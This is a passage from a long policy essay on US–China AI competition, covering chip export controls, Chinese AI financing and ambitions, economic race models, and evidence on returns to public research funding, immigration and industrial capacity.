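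The argument for sales also depends on each Nvidia chip sold in China taking a sale from Huawei. This is doubtful while a shortage of memory limits Huawei's production. If Huawei can sell every chip it makes, Nvidia's H200s mostly add to China's total computing power rather than replace Huawei chips. Nvidia's sales could still weaken Huawei in the long run by giving programmers less reason to improve Huawei's software and investors less reason to pay for new memory factories.

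### Evidence that would separate the two cases

The H200 decision allows a partial test of whether chip sales keep China dependent on Nvidia. If they do, laboratories that receive H200s should move their training back to Nvidia, and Huawei should have unsold chips or cut its plans for expansion. If Huawei still sells everything it makes and its software keeps improving at the same rate, the H200s will have given China extra compute without slowing its chip industry.

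Memory offers another test, because Huawei's stockpile should run out around the end of 2026. If Huawei's output then falls to what CXMT and XMC can support, the controls on HBM are working. If Chinese factories greatly exceed the 100,000 wafers a month that Epoch AI assumes for 2028, and their memory works well, the ban may have sped them up. Packaging is a useful comparison, because many of the tools for stacking dies are not controlled. If Chinese companies advanced as quickly in packaging as in memory, the ban would probably not be the reason for their progress.

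The rule on overseas data centres could help show whether American models lead because of compute. If officials enforce it, Chinese companies could lose access to as much as a third of their compute in 2027, on ChinaTalk's figures. If they then fell further behind American models, that would suggest that the compute mattered. If the gap stayed the same, that would suggest that they can manage with less. But Anthropic tightened its defences against distillation in the same autumn, which could also slow Chinese progress. To separate the two effects, analysts will need to compare companies that lost rented chips with companies that lost access to Claude, and several probably lost both.

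## Whether China is racing for the frontier

Chinese laboratories use smuggled chips, rent chips abroad and train on Claude's answers. They clearly want better models, but a country that only wanted to spread good, cheap models through its economy might do the same. The strategy's third premise is the stronger claim that China spends heavily to reach the frontier first. If China doesn't, the United States is closer to World Six, where it has a comfortable lead and more time for safety.

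### How to recognise racing

Four signs help tell the two kinds of country apart. One involves artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that matches or beats people at almost any mental task.

| Sign | A country that races | A country that follows and spreads |
|---|---|---|
| Training runs | Trains the largest models its chips and money allow | Trains models just good enough for its users |
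| State money | Goes to frontier laboratories | Goes to adoption, robots and data centres |
| Stated aims | AGI, or the world's best model | Use throughout the economy |
| Losses | Companies lose money on research that may never pay | Companies lose money only to win customers |

Self-sufficiency in chips is not on the list because both kinds of country would want it.

### What Beijing, the provinces and the companies want

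The leadership's published plans are mostly about using AI. The State Council, China's cabinet, issued its "AI Plus" plan in August 2025. According to American Affairs' *National Orchestration and Provincial Competition*, the plan aims for 70% integration of AI in six areas by 2027 and 90% by 2030, and mentions neither the United States nor competition. The Five-Year Plan for 2026 to 2030 mentions AI more than fifty times, nearly five times as often as the previous one. It calls on China to "seize the commanding heights of AI industrial applications", but also to speed up breakthroughs in core AI technologies, and the second goal sounds more like racing for the frontier.

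In *Competing AI strategies for the US and China*, Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution, a Washington think tank, told a House committee that Chinese policymakers have chosen to pursue a general-purpose technology that improves many industries rather than AGI (Chan, 2026). According to American Affairs, however, the central government hasn't settled on one approach, and there are signs that party officials have begun to take superintelligence seriously. This second view fits the Five-Year Plan better, though public plans are a poor guide to what leaders would do if they thought superintelligence was near.

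The ministries turn the plans into projects. In January 2026 the industry ministry and eight other agencies set targets for manufacturing, including a thousand industrial AI agents by 2027. The same ministry helps oversee a national AI investment fund of 60 billion yuan ($8.2 billion). An official said in October that the fund had backed a number of good projects. Sina's *中网投、中移动链长基金、国智投的 AI 项目投资统计* (2026) notes that the official gave no names or amounts. Even if frontier laboratories got all of the fund, it would equal only about 6% of what Chinese companies will spend on AI infrastructure this year.

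Provincial and city officials win promotion by producing visible results in the industries that Beijing favours, so they compete to attract AI companies. Many offer vouchers that pay 30 to 60% of the cost of renting computing power. Hangzhou, home of DeepSeek and Alibaba, offers up to $1.1 million per voucher, which is a lot for a start-up but about a thousandth of the cost of a billion-dollar training run. The city also encourages the spread of AI by paying developers 1 million yuan for making a model open source and 5 million yuan for products used in manufacturing and heavy industry.

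Several Chinese companies say they are racing. The chief executives of Moonshot and Z.ai have both named AGI as their mission. *How DeepSeek’s landmark funding cements founder’s grip amid heated AI rivalry* (Jiang, 2026) reports that DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, repeatedly told investors in May that AGI was his mission too. Alibaba's leadership shares the goal, though The Daily Star's *China’s slim AI budgets are self-reinforcing* calls it rare in China. Founders who are raising money have good reason to sound ambitious, but these companies also act on that ambition. Moonshot, for example, built Kimi K3, the largest open-weight model of its time, with far fewer chips than its American competitors have.

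State money is now reaching these companies too. The Information's *Behind DeepSeek’s $16 Billion Funding* reports that some of China's most powerful state-backed institutions invested in DeepSeek's October 2026 round, which was nearly twice the size of the national AI fund. Their investment is the best evidence so far that the state will pay for frontier models, although a minority stake in a popular company is a much smaller commitment than a national programme to build AGI.

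China's leading laboratories are racing for the frontier, while most government policy is about spreading the use of AI. Sullivan and Feldman judge a country by what its whole system does, and by that test China is racing, but without full commitment.

### Several races at once

Chan argues that Chinese companies and officials are running several races, and that the race to AGI isn't the main one. They compete to make models efficient, to get people to use them, and to build AI into cars, drones and robots, while the state pushes for self-sufficiency in chips. Chan thinks these priorities are partly Beijing's choice and partly due to China having too little compute and capital to compete with American companies on scale.

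It is hard to tell whether Chinese developers work on efficiency because they want their models to be widely used or because they are short of chips. Their models rely heavily on a "mixture of experts" design, which uses only some of the model's parameters for each word. They also store parameters less precisely. Using 4 bits for each parameter instead of 16 cuts the memory needed by three quarters, though it can make the model worse. These methods help a model spread by making it cheaper to run. They also let a laboratory with few chips train and serve a stronger model than it otherwise could, so a company racing for the frontier under export controls would do the same research.

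Robotics is a better test, because a country interested only in frontier language models would not invest so much in it. Robots are a key target of China's new $138 billion venture capital fund. But some Chinese researchers see robotics as a different route to the frontier, because they believe machines that learn from the physical world will reach AGI sooner than language models will.

Choyleva (2026) argues in *China is betting on spreading AI* that China can pursue the frontier and deploy AI widely at the same time. Kimi K3 supports this view, since it was a near-frontier model that anyone could download. The two goals conflict mainly when chips are scarce, because chips being used to answer users' questions can't be used to train the next model.

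### A brutal home market

Competition at home pushes Chinese companies towards the frontier regardless of what Beijing wants. Lin (2026) argues in *Forged in a Knife Fight* that market forces drive Chinese AI as much as the state does. Chinese commentators call the result *neijuan*, or "involution", meaning competition so fierce that nobody gains from it. In May 2024 ByteDance cut the price of its Doubao model by 99%, and Alibaba, Baidu and Tencent followed within days. Two years later DeepSeek cut the price of V4 Pro by 75%. Companies also poach each other's researchers, and more than thirty provincial governments support their own favoured companies. Anhui province's AI plan cites competition with other regions, rather than national security, as its reason for investing.

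New Chinese competitors keep entering the field. In October 2026, The Information's *China’s AI Model Race Is Just Getting More Crowded* described three large companies from other parts of the technology industry that had begun building their own models. Their American equivalents would be Apple, Epic Games and DoorDash.

This rivalry gives China many attempts at each problem, but it splits scarce chips among laboratories and destroys the profits that could pay for larger training runs. A government that wanted to win a race to AGI would probably merge some of these efforts. Beijing hasn't done so, which suggests either that it doesn't see AGI as urgent or that it can't control the provinces.

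Chinese companies are willing to lose money. Alibaba raised its capital spending by 75% in the second quarter of 2026 while its net profit fell by 75%, according to Bamboo Works' *China’s AI advances mask widening gap in private capital investment*. Alibaba then sold $10.2 billion of new shares to pay for more AI. Much of this spending goes on data centres that serve cloud customers, so not all of it is meant to reach the frontier.

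### What China can afford

The main limit besides chips is money. In *Examining China's AI Financing*, the American research firm Rhodium Group expects Chinese companies to double their spending on AI infrastructure to $139 billion in 2026. China's build-out would still be only 15 to 20% of the American level. Caixin Global (2026) reports similar estimates from the credit rating agency Moody's. The investment figures below come from Stan (2026), *China's AI financing gap*. The revenue figures are Rhodium's, listed by company in Huxiu's *美国智库替中国AI算了一笔账，发现了一些有意思的洞见* (2026).

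| Measure | China | United States | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Capital spending by the largest technology companies, 2026 | $140–165 billion | Over $785 billion | Caixin Global |
| Private investment in AI, 2025 | $12.4 billion | $285.9 billion | Stan |
| Annualised revenue from AI models | $10.7 billion | $105 billion (OpenAI and Anthropic only) | Huxiu |

The investment gap has probably narrowed since 2025, because DeepSeek's October round alone was larger than all private AI investment in China in 2025. But Anthropic raised more than $80 billion when it went public, according to Political Wire's *China’s AI Ambitions Are Running Into a Money Problem* (2026). Liang has said DeepSeek "simply can't afford to train the largest models".

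Low revenue is the harder problem, because companies can't rely on investors for decades. Chinese customers rarely pay for software, and the top chatbots are free. ByteDance's Doubao has more than 200 million daily users but earns less than 1 million yuan a day, or under two yuan (about 27 cents) per user a year. A standard task costs between 4 and 50 cents on most leading Chinese models, compared with $2 to $4 on the best Claude models. Revenue from models covers less than 8% of this year's infrastructure spending. Logan Wright, who co-wrote the Rhodium study, expects finance to matter more than chips in the long run.

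Founders also face political risk. In 2020, Beijing began a crackdown on technology companies whose most famous target was Jack Ma, the founder of Alibaba. *China's Resolve in the AI Race* (ChinaTechNews, 2026) reports that Chinese regulators more recently made Meta undo its purchase of the AI company Manus. Investors will pay less for a start-up if they can't later sell it to an American company. Still, Manus soon raised half a billion dollars on its own, according to *DeepSeek Raises $12B+, Manus Lands $500M After Its Meta Split* (Peng, 2026).

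In Freedom Frequency's *America and China*, published in November 2026, the analyst Dan Wang says he used to think China was better placed in the long run but has changed his mind. China had plenty of electricity, more researchers and a coherent effort to use AI throughout the economy, and seemed to lack only compute. Since then the compute gap has kept widening, and he thinks Chinese chips need at least another decade to come close to the best American ones. Chinese laboratories must also cope with a weak economy, official pressure to buy domestic chips, and a state that could treat them as it treated Jack Ma.

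Wang's argument is strong for the next few years. China has added roughly ten times as much generating capacity as the United States since 2020, but it can't use spare electricity to train models without chips. The argument is weaker over several decades, because the chip shortage could end while China keeps its engineers and power stations.

The state could also spend much more on AI than it does. According to figures Huxiu cites, AI will account for only 1.5 to 2% of all investment in China in 2027, so Beijing could double AI spending without transforming the economy. Cytera (2026), in *The AI Financial Fault Line*, argues that China's AI financing may survive a downturn better than America's. State investors can wait longer for a return, and China has used them before to build its solar and electric car industries. ChinaTalk's *Why China’s AI Bubble Is Also Industrial Policy* warns that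 the money is arriving faster than AI companies can absorb it. Patient capital is also less of an advantage in AI than in solar, because a frontier model loses most of its value within months, while a solar panel factory can copy a proven design and sell its output for years.

### How rivals behave in a long race

*Racing with Uncertainty* (Harris and Vickers, 1987) presents an economic model of two companies competing to reach a research breakthrough first. In the model, the leader tries harder than the follower, and both try harder when the gap between them is small.

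To see why in a simplified version, suppose two countries want a prize worth 100, and the first to get three steps ahead wins it. Each round costs each country 6, and either is equally likely to gain a step on the other. A country that drops out leaves the prize to its rival. The value of each position is the average value of the two that could follow it, minus the cost of the round.

| Position | Value after winning the round | Value after losing it | Value now |
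|---|---|---|---|
| One step ahead | 100 | 26 | 63 − 6 = 57 |
| Level | 57 | 7 | 32 − 6 = 26 |
| One step behind | 26 | 0 | 13 − 6 = 7 |
| Two steps behind | 7 | 0 | 3.5 − 6 = −2.5 |

A country two steps behind would lose 2.5 on average by continuing, so it drops out, and its rival can count on the full 100. With a one-step gap, winning the next round rather than losing it is worth 74 to the leader but only 26 to the follower, so the leader has more reason to spend.

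The result depends on how much each side values the prize. If it were worth 160 to the follower and the leader played as before, being one step behind would be worth 22. From two steps behind, an even chance of getting back to one step behind would then be worth 11, more than the 6 it cost, so the follower would keep going. *Perfect Equilibrium in a Model of a Race* (Harris and Vickers, 1985) likewise found, using an earlier model, that the winner depends on how much each side values the prize, how patient it is and how efficiently it makes progress.

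People behave roughly this way in the laboratory. In *Dynamic Patent Races with Absorptive Capacity*, Kassab and Xie (2025) had pairs of participants compete in a simulated patent race and found that they put in the most effort when they were level. But the contest in World Five has no finish line, and the country in second place can still sell its AI models and use them in its factories. A follower therefore has more reason to keep spending than these race models imply, though perhaps not enough to aim for first place.

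### Choosing where to compete

The strategist Andrew Marshall asked instead how to compete for decades against a rival who won't drop out. In RAND's *Langfristiger Wettbewerb mit den Sowjets* (1972), the German version of his report on the arms race with the Soviet Union, he argued that the United States should study the nature of the contest and clarify its own goals. His approach favours fields where America has a natural advantage and the rival must spend more to keep up. The Heritage Foundation's *The Competitive Strategies Concept* gives advanced technology and a productive economy as examples of such advantages.

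The rival's habits matter too. Marshall and his colleague Joseph Loftus saw that the German invasion had left the Soviet Union inclined to spend heavily on air defence, which had its own powerful branch of the armed forces (NIPP 2024). American bombers therefore had value beyond their military use if they kept the Soviets spending on air-defence radars and missiles instead of something more threatening.

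Applied to AI, the method compares what the United States spends on an advance with what China spends to match it. If the United States spends $10 billion on an advance that China can match for $5 billion, China comes out ahead. If China has to spend $30 billion, matching the advance takes more than a fifth of its AI infrastructure spending for 2026. *Fighting Hubris in AI Strategy* (Goujon, Reynolds and colleagues, 2026) rates the United States and its allies as dominant in chips and cloud computing, China as dominant in raw materials and connected devices, and the two sides as level in AI models. Marshall's rule would therefore favour competing on computing power over competing on models that China can match cheaply. The rule fits poorly with the strategy's plan to rebuild American manufacturing, where the United States would often be the side paying more.

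China can use the same method. By giving away strong models, its companies put pressure on the prices that pay for American research.

### Whether a larger lead would discourage Beijing

Chinese models are three to eight months behind, close enough that Harris and Vickers' model of races predicts high effort on both sides. A much larger American lead might persuade Chinese investors to give up. They are already nervous, and the STAR 50, a Chinese index of technology shares, fell by 43% between late July and 20 November.

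The history of chips suggests the opposite. China was already years behind when the American controls began, and Beijing responded by prioritising self-sufficiency across the whole supply chain, an effort Chan calls "Manhattan Project-like". In the example's terms, Beijing valued the prize enough to keep spending from two steps behind. Marshall might have welcomed this spending as a costly habit to exploit, but Soviet air defences did little for the Soviet economy, while a Chinese chip industry would be useful for decades.

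Dina (2026), in *China's AI funding surge mints a unicorn every 5 days*, similarly attributes the boom in Chinese AI funding to American pressure. The article came out in June, a month before share prices began to fall, so the boom may have owed more to investors' optimism.

In chips, however, Beijing was reacting to the threat of being cut off as well as to being behind. It would have less reason for alarm if American models pulled further ahead while China could still buy what it needed. It would have more reason for alarm if it came to believe that the leader could use AI to build superintelligence, because second place might then be worth very little.

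If the lead over China grew, private investors would probably put less money into Chinese AI companies because they need a return, and Beijing would probably be under pressure to replace that money. China might then have fewer laboratories at the frontier, with more state money behind each.

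## What research funding adds to a lead

If private investors gave up on Chinese AI, Beijing could pay for more of the research itself. The strategy would have Washington fund research in good times and bad, because its fourth premise is that research funding advances the frontier, so spending now leads to an advantage later. Economists have good evidence that public research makes a country richer, but much less evidence that it puts a country further ahead of its rivals.

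### Why governments pay for research

Companies underfund basic research, which is done to gain new knowledge without a particular product in mind, because other people get most of the benefit. Suppose a project would cost $10 million and produce benefits worth $50 million, of which the company would receive only $6 million. The world would gain $40 million overall, but the company would lose $4 million, so it doesn't start the project. Economists call the benefits to others spillovers, and they are the standard argument for public funding.

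Spillovers are also the main difficulty for a strategy that aims at a lead, because published findings help rivals too. If a project cost the United States $10 million and produced $30 million in benefits for Americans and $20 million for Chinese companies that read the results, both countries would be $20 million better off. The project would be well worth funding, but it wouldn't put the United States any further ahead.

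Secrecy would keep more of the benefit away from China, but also away from other Americans, which would defeat much of the purpose of public funding. Premise 4 therefore depends on whether some benefits of research stay in the country that paid for it even when the findings spread abroad.

### What past programmes achieved

The broadest evidence comes from American budget history. In *The Returns to Government R&D*, Fieldhouse and Mertens (2023) reviewed every major change since the Second World War in the research budgets of the Defense Department, the Energy Department, NASA, the National Institutes of Health and the National Science Foundation (NSF). They identified the changes that businesses had not expected and that had little to do with the state of the economy, then tracked productivity for 15 years after each of them.

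A 1% rise in the government's research capital, the accumulated value of its past research, eventually raised business productivity by about 0.2%. Some of that came from schools, roads and other public works that states built in the same years. Excluding their contribution, the direct effect was about 0.11%, or 0.06% for a 1% rise in non-defence research capital alone. Non-defence research capital averaged only 3.9% of GDP, so an extra dollar of it added roughly $1.54 (0.06 / 0.039) to output each year. Fieldhouse and Mertens' own estimates of the annual return range from 140% to 210%.

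The gains became clear only after 8 to 15 years, so money that Congress provides for 2027 might show results between 2035 and 2042. That is far too late to protect a lead of a few months, so the funding makes sense only in a contest that lasts for decades, as in World Five. The results for defence research were inconclusive. Fieldhouse and Mertens measured only American productivity, so their results don't show how much other countries gained.

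Moretti, Steinwender and Van Reenen (2019), in *The Intellectual Spoils of War?*, did look abroad. They studied 26 industries over 23 years in the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries. Governments may favour industries that are already growing or rescue ones in trouble, so simply comparing industries would be misleading. The researchers instead used swings in defence research budgets, which tend to follow wars and changes of government, and calculated how much each industry would normally gain from them, which is a lot for aerospace and hardly anything for textiles.

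When public research money for an industry rose by 10%, companies in that industry spent about 5% more of their own money on research the next year. At average spending levels, that would be $6 of added private research for each extra public dollar. In data on individual French companies, the increase was only €0.85 for each extra public euro. The size of the effect is therefore very uncertain, but public money did not simply replace private money in either case.

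The effect also crossed borders. When public research funding abroad rose by 10%, giving more weight to countries with similar patents, a country's own companies spent about 9% more on research. Private research abroad had no such effect and sometimes seemed to discourage companies from doing their own. Moretti and colleagues suggest the difference may arise because governments fund more basic work or require recipients to publish. Most OECD members are American allies, so Washington may not mind helping them, but Chinese laboratories can also read the published research.

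### Benefits that stayed at home

The best evidence that public research can produce a lasting national advantage comes from the Second World War. Between 1940 and 1945, the Office of Scientific Research and Development signed more than 2,200 contracts with companies and universities for work that included radar, jet propulsion and penicillin. The contracts cost just over $9 billion in 2022 dollars, not much more than the NSF now spends in a year.

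In *America, Jump-Started*, Gross and Sampat (2023) compared patenting in places and technologies that received many wartime contracts with patenting in those that received few. The two groups had followed similar trends before the war. By 1970 the most heavily funded clusters were producing 40 to 50% more patents a year than unfunded ones. Later government contracts helped, but the growth didn't depend on them, and the wartime contractors didn't produce most of it themselves. New companies moved in or started up, and inventors learned from others nearby.

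Gross and Sampat then compared the United States with Britain and France. After the war, patenting in the most heavily funded technologies grew over 50% more in the United States. Among patents filed at the American patent office, the advantage of American inventors over foreign ones was nearly 80%. The comparison allows for each country's overall growth or decline, so general war damage can't explain the gap, but damage to particular industries, such as electronics, could. China today is also much better placed to use American research than Britain or France was in 1945.

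These results don't contradict those of Moretti and colleagues, because published findings can spread abroad while the people, companies and tacit knowledge that develop around a laboratory stay where they are. A grant that builds a lasting group of researchers may therefore add more to a national lead than one that produces the same papers from scattered teams.

### The moon programme

NASA's budget rose from about $7 billion in 1961 to $51 billion in 1966, in 2021 dollars. Kantor and Whalley (2025), in *Moonshot*, tried to separate growth NASA caused from growth that would have happened anyway, since NASA chose companies that were already good at space technology. They used declassified CIA reports to list the technologies in the Soviet space programme, then searched American patents from before 1958 for the same technologies. From this they identified which industries in which counties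 were suited to space work before the race began, and they followed manufacturing there until 1992.

In *Technological spillovers* (2025), an American Economic Association interview about the study, Kantor and Whalley say that the favoured industries grew by 35 to 50%, but neighbouring industries and counties didn't benefit. Each dollar of spending added only about 30 cents to output, and they found little evidence of higher productivity. The output estimate is sensitive to the method, since an earlier draft, Kantor and Whalley (2023), put it at $1.60.

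Kantor thinks the effects were small because NASA mostly combined existing ideas to meet a deadline. Private contractors employed about 90% of NASA's workforce in 1965, and universities less than 2%. Whalley advises judging such a programme by how much people value completing the mission. By that standard, the moon landing may have been worth its cost even if it did little for factories in Houston or Los Angeles.

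This is hard to reconcile with Fieldhouse and Mertens's findings, because NASA also received most of the extra non-defence money in their study. The difference may be partly because Kantor and Whalley looked only at manufacturing and left out NASA's own research centres and its spending at universities. But they estimated both local and national effects, and found both modest.

The disagreement matters for Sullivan's proposal to restore federal research funding to the level of the 1960s. Much of that decade's money went to NASA and the armed forces. If the government matched the total but spent it on another moonshot, the return might be far below the average of 140 to 210%.

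### The rising cost of new ideas

Even well-chosen research gets more expensive. Bloom, Jones and colleagues (2017), in *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?*, split economic growth into two parts:

growth = research productivity × number of researchers

Since the 1930s, American research effort has grown 23-fold while growth has fallen by almost half, so research productivity has fallen by a factor of 41, halving about every 13 years. For computer chips, it halves about every 10 years. Doubling the density of a chip in 2014 took 18 times as many researchers as it did in the early 1970s.

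To keep progress constant, a country would have to double its research effort every 13 years, or raise it by about 5.3% a year, on top of any rise in researchers' pay. If it kept its effort flat, progress would slow, but by less than half every 13 years. In one model Bloom and colleagues discuss, ideas get harder to find because researchers have already found the easier ones, so slower progress uses up the easy ideas more slowly. In that model, the rate of progress after *t* years would be 1 / (1 + 0.053*t*) of its current rate.

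| Years from now | Effort needed for constant progress, whole economy | Effort needed, chips | Progress with flat effort, whole economy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1.7 times today's | 2 times | 65% of today's rate |
| 20 | 2.9 times | 4 times | 49% |
| 30 | 5 times | 8 times | 39% |

Equitable Growth's *Must-Read* objects to the word "harder". After 25 doublings, chips are about 33 million times as dense as they were in the early 1970s, and the next doubling adds as much density as all the earlier ones put together, so it would be strange if it took no more people than the first. This is a fair objection to counting every doubling as the same achievement, but a government that wants chips to keep doubling in density still has to pay for the extra researchers.

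"Steady" funding therefore has to mean steadily growing funding. The leader also bears more of the rising cost because it has to find new ideas itself, while a follower can often read about them.

### American research budgets in 2026 and 2027

Recent American research budgets have not grown steadily. President Trump asked for a 36% cut to non-defence research for 2026, according to Borges's *Innovation Lightbulb*. His request would have given the Defense Department $112.9 billion, 62% of all federal research money, although $37.1 billion of this depended on a separate bill, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Federal Research and Development (R&D) Funding*. It would have moved money from non-defence research, which has the best evidence of high returns, to defence research, for which Fieldhouse and Mertens found no clear effect.

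Congress rejected most of these cuts in January 2026. *Congress Set to Finalize Science Budgets Rejecting Trump Cuts* (Zhang, 2026) reported that Congress changed most agencies' budgets by single-digit percentages. The National Institutes of Health got $47.2 billion, slightly more than the year before, after the president had proposed a cut of nearly 40%. The 2026 figures below come from AAU, an association of research universities, and the 2027 figures from *Appropriations Update*, a newsletter.

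| Agency | Change the president proposed for 2026 | Enacted for 2026 | House bill for 2027 |
|---|---|---|---|
| National Science Foundation | −56% | $8.75 billion (−3%) | $7 billion (−20%) |
| NASA science | −47% | $7.25 billion (−1%) | $6 billion (−17%) |
| Energy Department, Office of Science | −14% | $8.4 billion (+2%) | $8.53 billion (+1.5%) |

For 2027 the president again asked Congress to cut the NSF by more than half, to $4 billion. The House Appropriations Committee approved smaller cuts by 32 to 28 on party lines, according to ASME's *House Appropriators Advance FY 2027 Research Agency Cuts*. Even the Energy Department's increase is probably a cut after inflation, and none of the three budgets comes close to growing by 5.3% a year.

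In 2022, Congress authorised large increases in research funding through the CHIPS and Science Act. *The Social Returns to Public R&D* uses Fieldhouse and Mertens' results to estimate what would happen if Congress actually provided the money. Productivity would be 0.2 to 0.4% higher after seven years or more, and the extra non-defence research would add over $40 billion to output in the peak year.

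Researchers also need to know what the government will fund. Two White House documents released in July 2026 could change which scientists, groups and projects receive federal money, according to the Atlantic Council's *How will Trump's new science strategy change US research?* (2026). Repeated threats of deep cuts may do harm even when Congress rejects them, because a young scientist choosing a career can't know that Congress will reject the next one. If the advantage lies in research groups that take decades to form, this uncertainty weakens it.

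AERA's *House Appropriations Committee Advances FY 2027 CJS Bill Affecting NSF* reports that House appropriators want the NSF to pause its policies on free public access to the research it funds. A pause would do little to keep findings from China, whose universities subscribe to the major journals, and would be a bigger obstacle for small American companies without subscriptions.

### American and Chinese totals

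The most common measure for comparing countries adds up research spending by companies, government and universities, then adjusts for price differences, since a researcher's salary buys more in China. According to OECD figures, China spent roughly 95% as much as the United States in 2023. Chinese spending grew by 8.7% that year and American spending by 1.7%. If both had continued at those rates, China would have overtaken the United States in 2024.

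The price adjustment suits salaries better than chips and laboratory equipment, for which China pays at least as much as the United States does. At market exchange rates, China's total in 2023 was about half of America's. That lower figure is probably the better guide for AI, where so much of the money goes on chips.

About 7% of China's research and development spending goes to basic research, compared with about 15% in the United States. That makes sense for a country that can read other countries' basic research and spend its own money turning it into products. If American basic research shrank, China would have fewer findings to use, but so would American companies.

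### What public money can add to AI

Private investment in American AI in 2025 was about 33 times the NSF's entire budget for 2026. The government can't outspend the companies, and there is little reason to pay them to do more of what they already do. Moretti and colleagues suggest that public money may attract private research partly because companies lack credit or can't afford a laboratory's fixed costs. Neither is much of a problem for a company that can raise tens of billions of dollars, so public money is more useful where companies have little reason to spend.

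| Use of public money | Would companies pay anyway? | Would the benefit stay in the United States? |
|---|---|---|
| Computing for universities | Rarely | Partly, through the people who learn to use it |
| New AI methods | Mostly those that may pay off soon | Not for long, once researchers publish them |
| Chips and materials | For the next few generations | Often, because production needs tacit knowledge |
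| Measurement and safety | Less than the public would want | Partly, and sharing safety research does little harm |
| Training people | Too little, since trained staff can leave | For as long as they stay |

New methods can take decades to become useful, and they can spread to rivals, as reinforcement learning did. Andrew Barto and Richard Sutton developed much of it from the late 1970s, with money from the US Air Force and later the NSF. Decades later it became central to training models that reason step by step. OpenAI released the first such model in September 2024, and DeepSeek released R1 four months later. Both countries now use a method that American taxpayers helped to fund, and the American head start came from how OpenAI applied it.

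Research on chips has stayed out of China's reach for much longer. In the 1990s, scientists at three American national laboratories did much of the early work on extreme ultraviolet lithography, which uses light to print the finest patterns on today's best chips. The industry ended up in the Netherlands, with ASML, but its machines still depend on American parts, which helps Washington block their sale to China. Chinese engineers can read the early papers but still can't build a competitive machine, because the papers leave out most of the necessary knowledge.

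Measurement costs very little by comparison. The House Science Committee's *Unleashing the Golden Age of Science* (2026) describes a request for $27 million for CAISI, the government centre that tested DeepSeek and Kimi models, up from about $11 million. The same request would cut the budget of the agency that houses CAISI by more than half, though much of that cut comes from one-off projects ending. Better tests won't make models more capable, but the government needs to measure its lead to tell whether the strategy is working, and companies have an interest in flattering results. CAISI can also keep its test questions private, so publishing a score reveals little.

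The value of funding university computing is harder to judge. Academics without large numbers of chips can't check whether a new method works at the scale of a frontier model, and the companies that could check may keep the results secret. A shared public cluster would let more people try unfashionable ideas. But it would be too small to train a frontier model, and companies would still tempt the best students with more chips and higher pay.

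### Researchers from abroad

More research money buys more research only if there are people to do it. If the number of researchers were fixed, a 10% larger budget might just raise their pay by 10%. Moretti and colleagues found that public money in France mostly increased the number of research workers rather than their wages, and suggest that some of the added workers may have come from abroad. Immigration policy therefore affects how much research a budget can buy.

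American AI relies heavily on people from China. The think tank MacroPolo counted roughly the top fifth of authors at the NeurIPS conference as leading AI researchers. In 2022, 38% of those working at American institutions had earned their first degree in China and 37% in the United States. Most such researchers have stayed. The Carnegie Endowment for International Peace followed 100 leading Chinese researchers who worked at American institutions in 2019 and found that 87 were still at American institutions in 2025.

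The United States benefits from this spillover because China paid for the researchers' schooling, and American companies and universities get their work. A published idea helps both countries, but each researcher who stays adds to American tacit knowledge and leaves Chinese laboratories with one fewer skilled person.

American policy has made it harder for foreign researchers to move to the United States. In September 2025 President Trump imposed a $100,000 fee on new applications for the H-1B, the main visa for skilled workers, when the worker is outside the country. A frontier laboratory can easily afford this for a researcher it pays millions. For a junior researcher at a university, the fee may exceed a year's salary. China introduced a new visa for young scientists and engineers the following month.

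The case for restrictions is that some researchers may take secrets home. In 2024 prosecutors charged Linwei Ding, a Chinese engineer at Google, with stealing files about its AI chips and supercomputers. Limiting who can see model weights or chip designs is a sensible response. Keeping out all Chinese researchers would do much more harm, because it would turn away the large majority who stay and add to the American lead. China already has more authors at NeurIPS than the United States, and many of DeepSeek's researchers trained entirely in China, so researchers the United States turned away would have good laboratories to join.

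### When AI does the research

Anthropic estimates that AI already leads about a quarter of its research and development. In Bloom and colleagues' equation, AI agents would count as extra researchers. If the number of agents depended mainly on chips, a dollar spent on compute might produce more ideas than a dollar spent on grants.

This could help the United States, whose advantage over China is much larger in compute than in research spending. It could also offset the growing research effort needed to produce new ideas. A fivefold increase in that effort over 30 years looks very expensive if it means hiring people, but not if AI does most of the extra work. The objection weakens the case for grants more than the case for the strategy as a whole.

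This argument is strongest in mathematics and software, where a computer can check the answer. Research on AI methods also needs chips to run its experiments, so a grant that pays for salaries but not computing may achieve little. The median OpenAI researcher's AI agents cost $2,400 a day, or about $600,000 over 250 working days. The NSF's whole 2026 budget would cover that cost for fewer than 15,000 researchers, with nothing left for salaries or equipment.

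In chemistry, biology and materials science, someone still has to make and test the substances that AI suggests. If AI produces promising ideas much faster, laboratories and instruments become the bottleneck, and money spent on them becomes more valuable. AI also needs data from past experiments. Google DeepMind trained AlphaFold, which predicts the shapes of proteins, on a public archive that scientists had been filling since the 1970s, largely with government support.

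President Trump launched the Genesis Mission by executive order in November 2025. Under the order, the Energy Department is to connect its supercomputers and scientific data, use them to train AI models, and let AI direct experiments in robotic laboratories. The department aims to double the productivity of American research within a decade, which, on Bloom and colleagues' figures, would offset about 13 years of decline. But an executive order can't provide money, so the programme's size depends on Congress.

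The Genesis Mission could also avoid part of the spillover problem. The Energy Department can't stop Chinese scientists from reading a published paper, but it can decide who uses its robotic laboratories and unpublished data. But if it restricted access too tightly, American universities and small companies would also lose much of the benefit.

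## What factories, power and robots add to a lead

The strategy's fifth premise is that industrial capacity turns ideas into lasting power. Research findings spread easily, and anyone can download an open-weight model in hours, but factories, power stations and a workforce that knows how to make chips take years to build. They also usually improve with use, because workers learn from their mistakes. A lead in industry could therefore outlast a lead in models by decades, which is a problem for the United States because China already holds much of the industrial lead.

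### Four kinds of technology

*Tech Edge* (Girishankar, 2026), a report from the Washington think tank CSIS, sorts technologies by how widely the economy uses them and how complex a supplier network they need.

| Kind | Use | Supply network | Examples | Leaders |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stack | Wide | Complex | AI, advanced chips | United States, with allies making many of the parts |
| Precision | Narrow | Complex | Jet engines, lithography machines | United States in jet engines, the Netherlands in lithography |
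| Production | Wide | Simpler | Machine tools | Japan and Europe at the high end |
| Base | Narrow | Simpler | Rare earths, steel, batteries | China |

Part of the reason is that China's state investors are more patient than American private ones. This helps China most in base technologies, where profits are low and the companies that can bear losses longest often win the market.

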